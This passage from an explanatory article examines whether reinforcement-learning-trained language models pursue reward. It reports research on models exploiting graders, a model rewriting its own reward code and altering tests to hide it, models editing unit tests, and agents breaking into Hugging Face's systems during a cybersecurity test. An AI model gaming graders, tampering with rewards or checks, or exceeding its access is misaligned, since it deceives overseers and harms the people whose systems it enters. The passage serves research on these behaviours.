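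Written reasoning of this kind is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of its employees' recent conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of model turns in ChatGPT. These rates aren't comparable, because they come from different models and count different things. Both leave out any metagaming that the models didn't write down or that the automatic filter missed. Still, they are so far below the rates in the table that those tests are not a sound basis for estimating how often a typical user meets this behaviour.

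### Grader representations inside Claude

Anthropic has looked for unwritten thoughts about graders. Its main tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns a network's internal activity at one token into a short text description. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports a search of reinforcement learning episodes that sampled 50 random tokens from each. In about 5% of episodes, the descriptions referred to a grader although neither the prompt nor the model's own text had mentioned one. In 0.5% of all episodes, including those whose prompts did mention grading, the model seemed to be adapting its work to exploit the grader.

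Anthropic does not trust these figures to be precise. The tool can invent content, and sampling 50 tokens from a long episode could miss a lot. Other Claude models judged what the descriptions meant, and the critique *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that agreement may reflect shared assumptions when the evaluators and the evaluated model come mostly from the same family.

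A more detailed investigation followed in Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same network with different safeguards. Anthropic sorted its coding environments by how easily a model could exploit the grader. Signs that the model was aware of grading were much more common where the grader was easier to exploit, and they increased there during training. Most reflected a passive belief that somebody would grade the work. Anthropic also compared the model's internal activity with the activity produced by prompts about grading, and found similar results.

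Anthropic then recorded the network's internal activity for the prompt "The Assistant is writing code:" and for longer versions with a statement that the code was part of training and would be graded. The difference between the two gives a direction that represents being graded. When Anthropic pushed the network's activity away from that direction in the riskier environments, the model earned less reward for its behaviour. It was less likely to flag small decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct or announce that it was following the user's instructions.

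This is the best evidence so far that a representation of the grader helps to cause rewarded behaviour, because the intervention changed the representation directly. To test whether the network searches for reward internally, someone would have to alter an estimate of the score that each possible program would get, and nobody did. The intervention mainly affected how the model presented its work. Its programs stayed much the same, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour.

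The researchers found little awareness of graders in records of the model's real work inside Anthropic. When they edited training prompts to look more like real use, the model drew less attention to its conduct, but its awareness of graders fell only modestly. Something else about the training prompts must therefore have contributed to this awareness. All of these experiments used a different version of the model from the one Anthropic released.

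### Reward tampering and Turner's predictions

Unlike the experiments above, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) gave a model the chance to rewrite its own reward. The researchers trained a version of Claude on a series of increasingly serious ways to game a task, from flattery to altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. They then gave the model access to the code that computed its reward, which they had never trained it to change. In 32,768 trials, it rewrote its reward 45 times, and in 7 of those it also changed the tests to hide what it had done.

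That is a rate of about 0.14%. It supports Turner's claim that reward training doesn't ordinarily produce models that pursue the reward signal itself, since even a curriculum of cheating rarely led to tampering. But the researchers were worried that the model tampered at all, because its training had never rewarded tampering. The model is also far weaker than those of 2026, and the count would not include a model that chose actions only for the sake of reward but left the code alone.

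Turner has turned his claim into two predictions that could fail. The first would fail if somebody published a result about a model trained by reinforcement learning that met three conditions:

- Given a clear choice, the model takes more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward, more than 70% of the time and across varied tasks.
- The behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or demonstrations of doing so.
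- The model tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it.

The late checkpoint's 87% is above 70%, but it measures a different choice from Turner's. The model completed the task by breaking the promise, so it didn't have to choose between reward and task completion. The coding style experiments don't involve Turner's choice either, because a program can work whichever kind of quotation mark it uses.

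The odd-number test comes closer, because a model that answers 4 gets the reward but fails to do what the user asked. Turner defines a reward optimiser by this kind of preference, so a model that behaved this way reliably and across many tasks would fit his definition. It would still not meet the criterion for his prediction, because returning an even number does not tamper with the reward signal, as the third condition requires. That condition makes the prediction much harder to refute than if it relied on the definition alone.

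Redwood's models edit the unit tests that determine their reward. They are the strongest candidates, but Højmark and colleagues measured their coding style and did not test whether they would choose a broken program recorded as passing over a working one recorded as failing. Editing the tests had also earned reward in training, so it could be a habit, and the training covered only code. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR concluded the following month that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

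The published results of 2026 show that a model's beliefs about a grader can change what it does, and that this sensitivity grew during at least one large training run. They do not meet Turner's criterion, which requires the model to give up the task and pursue the reward signal. Højmark and colleagues use a broader criterion, which counts any model that acts on such beliefs, whatever its final aim.

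His second prediction would fail only if the first failed and someone also showed that the behaviour did not come from stories about AI in the training text, for example by reproducing it in a model trained on no text about AI. The o3 checkpoints would be poor subjects for that test because they had evidently been trained on a great deal of text about AI safety. In five of OpenAI's alignment tests, "Redwood" appeared in their reasoning more often than "OpenAI".
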